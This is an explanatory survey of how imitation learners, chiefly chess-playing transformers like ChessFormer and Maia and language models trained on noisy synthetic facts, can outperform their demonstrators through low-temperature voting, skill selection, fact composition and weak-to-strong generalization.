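The theorem's independence assumption is hard to satisfy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who never communicate can still make the same errors because they have seen the same evidence or learned to think about the problem in the same way. Two amateurs in different games, for example, may have learned the same opening from the same video. We can recover independence by holding these shared influences fixed, but voters must then be right more often than wrong under each set of influences,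 including misleading ones.

A chess learner faces this problem because it takes a separate vote in every position. Within a single position, different players' choices may be close to independent. But even if they are perfectly independent in the trap example, the vote still fails. The vote succeeds only when the right move is the most common one in that particular position, and good average play over all positions doesn't ensure this.

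### Tests with controlled errors

Abreu and colleagues tested the mechanism with facts instead of moves. They took the structure of a real database of about 54,500 facts and replaced the people, places and other entities with invented ones, so that a language model could not already have learned the answers. For each fact, they gave each simulated source the true version with a fixed probability. Otherwise, the source got a false version, in which a random entity of the same type replaced one of the fact's two entities. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the 10 million short paragraphs these sources wrote. They then gave the model the beginning of a sentence stating a fact and checked whether it supplied the right ending.

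With 100 sources who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near the level of a single source. Temperature zero does better because, on average, 20 sources agree on the true version of a fact, while the other 80 have separately picked random errors. When there are many entities to choose from, more than a few sources rarely pick the same false version.

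Proposition 3 needs only a long record of one player, because the player's slips are fresh each time. Each source in this experiment instead has fixed beliefs and repeats the same error whenever the subject comes up, so even ten million paragraphs from one source would not contradict its mistakes. Abreu and colleagues therefore varied the number of sources, and the model did much better than each source only when there were enough of them.

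What happens when the errors follow a pattern? Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they came from a single false rule for each type of problem. The largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, always wrote its most probable next character. It solved 52.8% of the test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rules. (One of the four problem types was too hard for these models in either case.)

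Counting votes problem by problem would give a tie, since every problem has one right solution and one wrong one. But when the errors are random, the model can't predict which error goes with which problem, so it spreads its probability over many possible errors and the correct answer can come out ahead. If the errors follow a consistent rule, the model can learn it, and the wrong answer keeps its whole share of the probability. Krestnikov also checked whether the models simply preferred the truth. In a model with 12 million parameters, the correct solution had only 32% of the probability when weighed against all the random errors together, yet the model solved 46.7% of the test problems, compared with 31.7% under the false rules. So the right answer can win with a minority of the probability, as in the first chess example. When Krestnikov raised the share of solutions following the false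 rule to 80%, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

### Voting across similar situations

Most chess positions after the opening occur only once in a record, so the learner has to pool votes from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real chess differs from their theory in this way, and argue that their model makes up for the difference by representing similar games in similar ways.

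Such pooling can work in image classification. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 random labels for every correct one. Because some random labels were right by chance, the right digit had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.9%. The best network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. In most of these experiments the same image appeared many times with different labels, but the results were almost identical when every noisy label belonged to a different image. In that case no single image had enough labels to show which was most common, so the network must have combined evidence from images that looked alike.

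They also scattered the errors less evenly, giving some wrong digits more of the labels than others. This did little harm until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one, which is the limit expected from the voting argument. With more noise, the network needed more data. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

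Pooling can cause mistakes in chess, where moving one pawn can turn a good capture into a losing one. If the model treats the two positions as alike, the votes from the more common position will decide the move in the rarer one. Voting therefore works only if the right action is the most common one among the situations the model treats as similar. This condition is much easier to meet when errors are scattered, because the right action can then lead with a small share of the votes.

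### How scattered are human errors?

Chess players' errors are only partly scattered. Anderson and colleagues found that players in aggregate favour moves that are not blunders, but this is weak evidence about any one position. CSSLab (2020), which developed Maia, a program that predicts human moves, gives more direct evidence. When a player makes a terrible mistake, such as losing the queen for nothing, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. If the prediction is the model's most probable move, a low temperature will make the model play the mistake every time rather than remove it. CSSLab also points out that Maia captures a distinctive style for players rated 1100, which a model could not do if human play were a mixture of good moves and random blunders.

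*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a post for Lichess users by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares the version of Maia trained on 1100-rated players to a committee of such players. The players' individual mistakes tend to average out, but many human-like blunders remain.

A committee like this can still be stronger than its members, because the vote doesn't have to be right everywhere. Suppose amateurs find the best move 40% of the time in every position, and it is their most common move in 70% of positions, while a trap is more common in the other 30%. Voting then finds the best move 70% of the time, compared with 40% for plain imitation. If the best individual player finds it 55% of the time, voting beats that player too. It would lose to that player if a trap were the most common move in more than 45% of positions.

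This calculation treats all positions as equally important, but a trap that loses a queen can outweigh many small improvements. Voting also makes the remaining errors more predictable. A player might fall for a trap 45% of the time, but a learner near temperature zero falls for it whenever the position comes up, so an opponent who discovers the trap can use it repeatedly.

### Good moves that few players find

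Equal voting also gives unreliable annotators as much weight as reliable ones. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability while training a language model on their labels. Its advantage over plain training was largest when two nearly random annotators outnumbered a single reliable one. The errors in that test were uniform, which favours voting, but the plain model still fit the noise. With limited data, the wrong answer can win a vote that the right answer should win in the long run, and giving the reliable annotator more weight makes this less likely.

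A vote also can't pick out a good move that only a few demonstrators play. In the earlier example, one player in five knows to play the winning bishop sacrifice, but the vote goes to the more popular knight move, and more games with the same proportions would only make that result more certain. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors by vote is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

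## Chess learned from amateur games

The best-known test of the voting mechanism was in chess. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Maia 1, the version of Maia that learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200, consistently played at around 1500. They built a set of models called ChessFormer to find out whether this would happen under controlled conditions, and where it would stop.

### How the experiment worked

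Zhang and colleagues took their training data from Lichess's public database of human games, using games from January to October 2023, about a billion in all. They made three training sets by capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a separate model on each. Each cap is only an upper limit, so the 1500 set also includes players rated 1000. Each model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It has 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a current language model.

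ChessFormer's only input is the text of the game so far, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", which it reads one character at a time to predict the next character. It isn't given the rules, and nothing prevents it from writing an illegal move. To play sensibly, it has to work out from the text where every piece stands. The text omits the players' ratings and gives the result only after the last move, so a model that reads from left to right can't use the result to choose its moves.

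The model writes moves one character at a time, so the vote differs slightly from the one in the theory, which treats a move as a single choice. Suppose 40% of players choose e4, 35% choose Nf3 and 25% choose Nc3. The most common move is e4, but 60% of the moves start with N. At a temperature near zero, the model therefore writes N, then f3, and plays a move that only 35% of the players chose.

The team rated the models by playing them against Stockfish 16.1, a chess engine with adjustable strength, which had a tenth of a second per move. To place Stockfish on the Lichess rating scale, they first had its levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots. The levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.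 At a temperature near zero, the extra attempts usually don't help because the model repeats the same illegal move.

The 300 games are enough to tell a player rated 1500 from one rated 1000, because the expected difference in their scores is too large to be luck. By the Elo formula, the first would score about 43, 12 and 2 points in the three matches, or 57 in total, and the second would score about 5 in total. The calibration of level 1's rating is a bigger worry, since most of the points come from games against that level. If its rating of 1552 is off by 45 points, the ratings of the ChessFormer models will be off by a similar amount.

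### Two models beat their caps and one did not

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both played better than anyone in their data. The paper's summary puts both at "around 1500", but a later passage gives about 1450 for the 1000 model, which is probably the better figure because it is more specific. At 1450, that model is about 450 points above its cap and has an expected score of 0.93 against a player rated 1000. The 1300 model is about 200 points above its cap. Ratings are estimates, so some players in the data were a little stronger than their ratings, but that doesn't come close to explaining a 450-point margin.

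The model trained on players rated below 1500 played about as well as the best of them. The other two models exceeded the rating caps on their training data only at low sampling temperatures, as the averaging result predicts.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model had played against Stockfish level 1 at the lowest temperature. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. They also checked how often the model's moves were among Stockfish's top-rated moves.

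| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain is 2.15 percentage points per move, but it is very uneven. In most positions a lower temperature changes little, and in a few it adds more than 5 percentage points. In one of the paper's examples, the queen can take either a bishop or a rook, but both captures lose the queen on the next turn. As the temperature falls, the model settles on taking a pawn with check instead. We would expect this pattern from a vote, because the choice between reasonable moves hardly matters, and the benefit comes from positions where a minority of players would have made a game-losing mistake.

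The 2.15 points per move don't translate directly into results. Over an average game of 38 moves, they would add up to 82 points, which is impossible for a model that still loses to this opponent more often than it wins. Stockfish's estimate reflects how strong players would do from the position, but the model often loses the advantage a few moves later.

### Why did the 1500 model stop?

Zhang and colleagues think that the 1500 model had less varied data. They measured variety by the *normalised entropy* of the players' moves in a position:

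$$H(s) = \frac{-\sum_a \pi_{\text{pool}}(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi_{\text{pool}}(a \mid s)}{\log_2 |A(s)|}$$

where |*A*(*s*)| is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players spread evenly over all of them. With 30 legal moves, a position where 40% of players choose one move and six other moves get 10% each has a value of 0.51. If 70% agree and three other moves get 10% each, it is 0.28.

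They sampled a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, around 3,000 per set. The average entropy of the moves in these positions fell as the rating cap rose. They interpret this to mean that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 with some added noise, which a vote can remove, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a noisy 2000.

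This may be right, but the measurement is weak support for it. Entropy is high whenever players disagree, even if they are split evenly between two good opening moves and a vote has nothing to correct. The positions with enough data are also mostly openings, because later ones rarely repeat. Finally, stronger players agree more often, so the entropy would have fallen even if something else was holding the 1500 model back.

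That something else may be a limit on how well a transformer of this size, with this much training, can play without seeing the board, whatever data it learns from. The caps were 500 points apart, yet all three models ended up close to 1500. Such a model would sometimes lose track of a piece and make blunders that no player in the training games made. If so, the 1000 and 1300 models would still have exceeded their demonstrators, but the 1500 model would have reached its own limit at about the level of its strongest demonstrators.

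The training details fit this. The paper lists 100,000 training steps of 125,000 characters each, or 12.5 billion characters. At about 400 characters a game, that is roughly 30 million of the billion games available. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was scheduled to fall over 400,000 steps, so it was still close to its starting value when training ended. Models usually improve further as the rate falls.

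### Similar models trained on stronger players

If the limit lies in the model, training the same kind of model on games by stronger players should not help much. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes nearly the same design, and Zhang and colleagues built on its code. The training set was 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1690, and training ran through about 60 billion characters, roughly five times as many as for ChessFormer. A 16-layer model with 50 million parameters scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. That score implies a rating of about 1400 for the model, well below the average player in its training data.

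A model with half as many layers scored only 46% after the same training on the same games. The data can't explain the difference, which amounts to almost 130 rating points.

Karvonen also ran an experiment, designed for another purpose, that bears on this question. The models form an internal estimate of the players' strength, because this helps to predict their moves. Karvonen recorded the average internal activity in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and added the difference to the model's activity while it played. This pushes the model towards predicting what a strong player would do. If imitating mediocre players had been keeping the model below its full ability, its results should have improved sharply. In 5,000 games from the normal starting position, its score against Stockfish rose from 69.6% to 72.3%, or about 23 rating points. Karvonen suggests that the players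 in the data were already better than the model, so there was little ability left to release.

After 20 random opening moves, the same intervention raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Chaotic positions seem to make the model predict weak play, even though it can play better. *Playing Dumb* found similar unused ability in Maia-2. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy at the weakest setting from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions that Maia-2 solves when set to imitate strong players. A model that plays badly may therefore be capable of better play, but Karvonen's result from the normal starting position suggests that unused ability was not the main problem there.

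Playing without seeing the board is a more likely cause. Karvonen trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, and they correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, or all but about one square in every four positions. Some of those errors may come from the classifiers, but misplacing one bishop can be enough to lose a queen. The model also made legal moves 99.8% of the time, which means about a 7% chance of at least one illegal attempt over 38 moves.

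Gouverneur's *Chess-GPT* reports on a near-replication of Karvonen's work, done in 2025 by Aron Malmborg and Edwin Östlund for their bachelor's thesis at KTH, a Swedish university. They also used 16 million Lichess games, with an average rating of about 1650, but their models read whole moves rather than characters. The larger model, with 52 million parameters, scored 36% against Stockfish's lowest level, which gave it a rating of 1198. The smaller one was rated 1121.

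The most useful part of the thesis is its analysis of individual moves. The model's median move cost it 11 hundredths of a pawn compared with the best available, while the median human move in the data cost 16. But 14% of the model's moves were blunders, compared with 11% of the humans' moves. Its ordinary moves were better than those of its demonstrators, and its rare disasters were more frequent. A vote would produce the better ordinary moves, and a model that sometimes misreads the board would produce the extra disasters. (Gouverneur describes the program as sampling its moves, so some of the blunders may be human ones that a lower temperature would have removed.)

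These ratings are not directly comparable with the players' ratings, because Karvonen and the KTH students used a scale on which Stockfish's level 0 is about 1300, and Lichess ratings run higher. Zhang and colleagues measured level 1 at 1552 on Lichess. *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a conversion formula that puts level 0 about 100 points below level 1. Level 0 would then be about 1450 on Lichess, so both results should be raised by roughly 150 points.

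| Model playing without a board | Players in its data | Approximate Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | below 1000 | 1450 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | below 1300 | 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | below 1500 | 1500 |
| Karvonen, 16 layers | average 1690 | 1550 |
| Gouverneur, 16 layers | average 1650 | 1350 |

The conversion is rough, but even with converted ratings, the last two models are weaker than the average player they learned from. Training on players who average almost 1700, instead of players below 1000, raised the model's rating by about 100 points in one case and lowered it by 100 in the other. That is hard to explain if the training data limited how well the models could play.

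The ceiling varies, though, and seems to depend a great deal on how well the model is trained. Karvonen's earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), reports a rating of about 1300 after one day of training and 1500 after a few more days. Hugging Face's *chessLLM*, a character-level model with 94 million parameters, learned from players rated 1500 to 2499 but plays at only about 1131, so size alone doesn't raise the ceiling.

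Training ChessFormer 1500 again with several times the parameters, or with the board as input, would settle whether less varied data is the problem. If it is, the model's rating should still stop at 1500. None of these later projects ran this experiment, but the Maia models come fairly close.

### Maia, which sees the board

Maia Chess describes nine models, each trained on 12 million games from a single rating band, ranging from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. The models get the current position as input, so they don't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves. Judging by the total Monroe and colleagues list for all nine, each has about 10 million parameters, a fifth as many as ChessFormer.

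Different snapshots of its Lichess page show the bot for the lowest rating band at 1520 in bullet (the fastest games), 1459 in blitz, 1510 in rapid and 1582 in classical. The best player in that band was rated 1199, so the bot exceeds the band by 260 to 383 points. Its expected score against that player would be between 0.82 and 0.90. "Around 1500" is a fair summary of its strength, but its ratings vary by more than 120 points between time controls, so small differences in rating shouldn't be taken seriously.

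Anderson and colleagues, who built Maia, report that each of the nine Maia models plays above the rating band it learned from, but they don't say by how much. Their result is the most important evidence on the 1500 puzzle. If players around 1500 make errors too alike for a vote to remove, then the Maia trained on players from 1500 to 1599 should have stalled, and the one trained on players above 1900 even more so. The Maia models' training data should also be less varied than ChessFormer's, since each band excludes all weaker players.

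This result, together with those for blind models, makes a limit in the model the better explanation for ChessFormer 1500, though variety may still matter. We don't know whether the margin shrinks from the lowest Maia to the highest, but we would expect it to, because stronger players make fewer scattered errors to remove.

Later work suggests how much of a model's capacity goes into reconstructing the board from the moves. Monroe and colleagues compare their Maia-3 models with Allie, a model that reads the moves of the game as text. Allie predicts 55.7% of human moves with 355 million parameters. The smallest Maia-3, which is given the board position, predicts 55.4% with 5 million. The two models also differ in architecture, so the board input can't explain the whole difference in size. These figures measure how well the models predict human moves, not how well they play.

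### Keeping the positions and replacing the moves

Positions from weak games can be good to learn from even when the players' moves are bad examples. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess but used the chess engine Stockfish 16, instead of the players' moves, as the guide to good play. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15 billion labels, or about 1,500 per game. The team released them as the ChessBench dataset.

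A transformer then learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess.

That number comes from games against humans. A forum post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, points out that the model's rating was only 2299 when it played mostly against other bots. The lower rating is fairer to compare with ChessFormer's, which also depends on games between programs. Even with the lower rating, the gap is about 800 points.

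However, this model differs from ChessFormer in several ways at once. It is more than five times the size, takes the board position as input, and has a far better teacher. Monroe and colleagues tested the smallest version, which has 9 million parameters, and rated it at 2044 on a scale that sets the largest at 2299. Maia 1 is a good comparison for this version because it also takes the board position as input, has about 10 million parameters, and learned from positions in human games. Maia 1 learned to copy the moves of players rated 1100 to 1199 and plays at about 1500. The 9-million-parameter model learned to copy Stockfish's evaluations and plays about 500 points better. The comparison is imperfect because the architectures differ and the positions didn't come only from weak players, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in labels.

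Positions from ordinary human games are therefore good enough to train a strong model if they are labelled well. But the model isn't an example of a learner exceeding its demonstrators, because its teacher, Stockfish, is much stronger than it is. It is still unclear whether games between players rated 1000 would be enough, since they often end before a balanced endgame appears and labelling can't add the missing positions.

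Gaps in the training data can make a model play much worse. Zhang, Han and colleagues trained ChessLLM, a language model with 3 billion parameters that reads the board as text, to name Stockfish's preferred move. Adding positions from long games to its training data raised its rating by 350 points.

ChessLLM's final strength is less certain. The paper reports a rating of 1788, based on a match against Stockfish level 2 in which ChessLLM scored 30.5 out of 100. By the Elo formula, that score puts ChessLLM about 143 points below its opponent, which the paper rates between 1570 and 1720. The formula gives a rating of roughly 1430 to 1630 when applied to all three of the paper's matches, and *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) puts the model's performance at 1530. ChessLLM was also allowed up to ten attempts to produce each legal move.

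A model with 300 times as many parameters as the 9-million-parameter version plays no better than Maia 1, even though it receives the board position as input and was trained on data from Stockfish. One likely reason is that it learned only which move Stockfish preferred. The smaller model learned the value of every legal move, including how bad the bad ones are, which is what a player most needs to know to avoid a blunder.

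### Fewer mistakes rather than new ideas

Zhang and colleagues thought that people worried about superintelligence might cite their result, so they cautioned that removing errors is not evidence of new ideas. Their results support this modest reading. Even at its best, the 1000 model agrees with Stockfish's first choice less than 30% of the time, and it loses more games than it wins against an opponent rated 1552. It can play at that level without any ideas that are new to players rated 1000, as long as it avoids the mistakes that most of them would have avoided on the same move.

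In follow-up work, Abreu and colleagues classify the ways an imitator can outperform its sources. They say the classification does not cover the harder case of "skill discovery", where a model would acquire an ability that none of its sources had.

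## Demonstrators with different strengths, and learners with knowledge of their own

Voting gives every demonstrator equal weight, and the proof that a perfect copy never beats the best demonstrator assumes the same. But in real data, the person who is good at something may supply most of the examples of it, because people tend to write about subjects they know and chess players steer towards positions they like.

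Suppose player A finds the right move 90% of the time in openings and 30% in endgames, while player B is the reverse. Each supplies 80% of the recorded moves in his or her strong phase. In either phase, a perfect copy that samples at temperature 1 is right

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$$

of the time. On a test with equal numbers of opening and endgame positions, each player averages 60%, so plain imitation exceeds both of them. It doesn't need a low temperature or any information about who is good at what. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*.

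The gain depends on who supplies the data. If both players contribute equally to each phase, the copy is right 60% of the time, the same as the players. If each supplies only 20% of the data for their own strong phase, the copy is right 42% of the time, worse than either player. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) gives astrology as an example of a subject where the people who talk most may be the least accurate. When asked about the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them as fact.

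Whether the learner outperforms the players also depends on the test. If the record has as many opening moves as endgame moves, 80% of A's moves are in openings, and A got 78% of all its moves right, the same as the learner. The learner does better only on a test that takes the players out of the positions they favoured. That is a fair test in chess, where the opponent influences which positions arise, but a specialist who can turn down unfamiliar work may lose little by being narrow.

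### When uneven data is enough

For two demonstrators *a* and *b*, let $r_a(s)$ be the expected reward of *a* in situation *s*, and $g_a(s)$ the share of the data there that comes from *a*. The copy beats *a* if the average of $g_b(r_b - r_a)$ over the test situations is positive, and it beats *b* if the average of $g_a(r_a - r_b)$ is positive. Adding these two inequalities gives Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues, which says that a copy can exceed both demonstrators only if

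$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(r_a(s) - r_b(s))\,(g_a(s) - g_b(s))\big] > 0$$

This means each demonstrator must tend to supply more of the data where they are the better of the two. For the two chess players, the expression equals 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in both phases.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient for the copy to beat both players. Suppose A is right 90% of the time everywhere, B is right 30% of the time everywhere, and A supplies 80% of the data. The expression is still 0.36 and the copy is still right 78% of the time, but it is now worse than A. We therefore have to check the two original inequalities separately.

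Abreu and colleagues tested selection on their database of invented facts. They divided it into 5,000 topics and gave each simulated source its own accuracy on each topic. Overall, each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A source with accuracy *c* on a topic wrote down each fact in it with probability αc + (1 − α). At α = 1, sources never wrote about topics they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, they wrote down a fact from such a topic one-fifth as often as a fact from a topic they had mastered. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough sources it was nearly perfect even when each source knew only 1% of the facts.

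The experiment was meant to cover misconceptions that non-experts share, but its wrong facts were again random substitutions, so voting could also help. Suppose 1,000 sources each know 1% of the topics perfectly and nothing about the rest, so that ten of them know any given fact. At α = 0.8, about 198 of the others write down a wrong version, so the true version gets only 5% of the mentions. It can still be the most common version because the wrong ones differ from each other.

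Selection has to be much stronger to overcome an error that everyone else shares. If nine players always fall for the same trap in a position, a lone specialist would have to reach that position more than nine times as often as each of them to outvote them.

### Working out who is good at what

A learner may be able to identify the good demonstrators even when they don't supply most of the data. ILEED, a method from Beliaev and colleagues, requires a record of who took each action but no ratings of the demonstrators. It assumes that a demonstrator either follows the optimal policy or slips and picks an action uniformly at random. The demonstrator's skill is the probability of following the optimal policy, which can vary with the situation. ILEED computes this probability from two short lists of numbers, one for the skills that the situation requires and one for how much of each skill the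 demonstrator has. It fits both lists and its estimate of the optimal policy together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

In an example from the paper, there are three possible actions, and the optimal policy chooses them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The first demonstrator does the same, while the second chooses them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Plain imitation averages the two and gets 60%, 20% and 20%. But the second demonstrator's choices match those of someone who follows the first demonstrator one time in seven and otherwise picks at random. ILEED can therefore treat the second demonstrator as an unskilled version of the first and recover the optimal policy.

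These choices would be equally likely if the optimal policy always took the first action, the first demonstrator followed it 70% of the time, and the second followed it 10% of the time. No amount of data from this one situation can rule out that explanation. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can identify the correct explanation by comparing situations that require overlapping skills, but the proof assumes that ILEED is given the skills each situation requires.

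In a test of ILEED, a simulated agent had three tasks: unlock a door, cross a strip of lava through a narrow gap, and walk to a green square. Each of three demonstrators had mastered one task. In the other two, they acted well with probability β and at random otherwise.

| β | Best demonstrator | Plain imitation | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
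| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ILEED far outperformed the demonstrators when they were very poor outside their specialities, but it did worse than the best demonstrator once β reached 0.5. At β = 0.01, it scored only 0.10 when it wasn't told which demonstrator produced each demonstration, and 0.19 when it had to assume that each demonstrator was equally skilled everywhere.

Plain imitation's score of 0.10 at β = 0.01 is surprisingly low given that the average demonstrator scored 0.40. One possible reason is that the demonstrators contributed equal numbers of actions rather than episodes. A demonstrator who wanders at random can take many steps to finish a task, or never finish it, so much of the data on a task may come from the people who are worst at it.

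The results with human data are more modest. On a robot task with six operators of mixed ability, ILEED averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for the strongest form of plain imitation. When all six operators' data went in together, both scored 78%. In chess endgames with only kings and pawns, ILEED sorted five groups of players into the correct order of strength without seeing their ratings. Its own play was still dreadful. By Stockfish's evaluation it lost an average of 3.27 pawns per move, against 4.00 for plain imitation and 12.30 for random moves. (A forced checkmate counted as 100 pawns, so a few disasters account for most of these losses.)

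ILEED's assumption that errors are random also creates a weakness. The method treats consistency as a sign of skill, so it could rate a player who always falls for the same trap as more expert than one who often avoids it.

### Combining what different people know

Selection at temperature 1 cannot take a learner past the best demonstrator in each situation, a limit of 90% for our two chess players. Cunningham's hardest of four standards for calling an AI superhuman requires it to do better than the best human on each question, even if that is a different person every time. To meet this standard, a learner needs something that no single demonstrator could have supplied.

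A learner can sometimes exceed its demonstrators by combining what they know. Suppose one demonstrator knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but a learner with both facts might.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with their invented facts, this time giving each source a single topic. They trained a billion-parameter language model on 6 million paragraphs of individual facts. To show it what a two-step question looks like, they added 80,000 two-step facts whose halves came from the same source. Then they asked questions whose halves came from different sources, so no single source could have answered them.

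The model answered 34% correctly. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type, such as the most common award, would have scored 20%. The model had learned almost all the individual facts, so in most cases it had both facts it needed but failed to combine them. Rephrasing the paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference.

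Why should a model learn to combine facts at all, when it could just memorise the examples? Abreu and colleagues suggest that it does so when combining is simpler. Memorising *D* two-step facts takes *D* entries in a table. Looking up one fact and then another takes only as many entries as there are single facts, *F*, plus some fixed cost κ for chaining the two lookups. A learner that prefers the smaller table will therefore combine facts when

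$$D \ge F + \kappa$$

*D* is limited in size because each two-step example has to come from within one source's knowledge. Even so, 80,000 examples is well above the roughly 54,500 single facts in the database, so the condition held unless κ is very large. The model still got two-thirds of the questions wrong. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, as the argument would suggest, but a real network evidently doesn't switch to the simpler solution as cleanly as the idealised learner does.

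Accuracy improved most, to over 60%, when the model wrote out the intermediate step, in this case the writer's name, before the answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns composition back into selection, because at least one source knows the answer to each individual step.

Clear examples outside the laboratory are harder to find. Cunningham notes that GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text, so some of its Catalan answers were probably unknown to any Catalan speaker. But he admitted in 2023 that he had not found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

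### Weak lessons for a capable student

A learner may also know things that its demonstrators don't. A large language model usually learns to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*, before it is trained for a particular task. Weak demonstrations may then only need to show the model which task to do, and the model can do it as well as its own knowledge allows.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known early test of this idea at OpenAI. They first trained a small model on correct answers, to act as the teacher. The teacher then answered new questions, mistakes included, and a larger model from the GPT-4 family trained on those answers. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

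$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. It would have recovered none of the gap if it had only matched the teacher.

On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%.

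The chess results are closer to the kind of imitation discussed so far, because the student had to produce a move. Each puzzle gave the moves of a game up to some position, and the student trained on the teacher's most probable next move for 50,000 puzzles. Students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, but when teacher and student were close in size, students could recover more than 40% of it. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on the language tasks they recovered more.

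All these models had already seen chess games in pretraining, and some students of much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model could solve with no puzzle training. A student can therefore outperform its teacher even when the training has made it worse. The students did better when two models of intermediate size were placed between teacher and student, with each model learning from the one before.

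These students beat their teachers, but it is also debatable whether they exceeded their demonstrators, because the chess games in their pretraining data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. If we count those players as demonstrators too, beating a weak teacher is much less impressive. Burns and colleagues call this problem *pretraining leakage*, and ran an image recognition test that avoids it. The student had learned from images without any labels, so it had never seen the task performed. Its teacher, an old network called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Prior knowledge can therefore help even when it doesn't include demonstrations of the task.

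Today's frontier models are even harder to interpret. They can do many things better than most of the people whose writing they learned from, but their developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results whether or not any human demonstrated how to get them. We therefore can't tell from their success how far imitation alone would have taken them. Cunningham gave a similar warning in 2023, when OpenAI was already training its GPT models on human ratings of their answers.

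### When the student copies the mistakes

Nothing in the training discourages the student from copying its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students did better partly because training ended before that point. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but correct answers are needed to identify that moment.

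Adding a term to the training loss that favours the student's own confident answers, even where the teacher disagrees, worked better. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, and sometimes did harm, when the teacher and student were close in ability.

How much a student copies its teacher's errors also depends on what kind of errors they are. In one experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared two teachers with the same accuracy. One used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its reasoning exactly, including the errors, and improved on it very little. The other gave correct answers with some flipped at random. The student could not predict which ones were flipped, and it became far more accurate than its teacher. As in a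 vote, scattered errors do less harm than systematic ones, but here it matters which errors this particular student can learn.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. Let *E*(*f*, *g*) be the average squared difference between the answers of *f* and *g*. Then, under certain assumptions,

$$E(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le E(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

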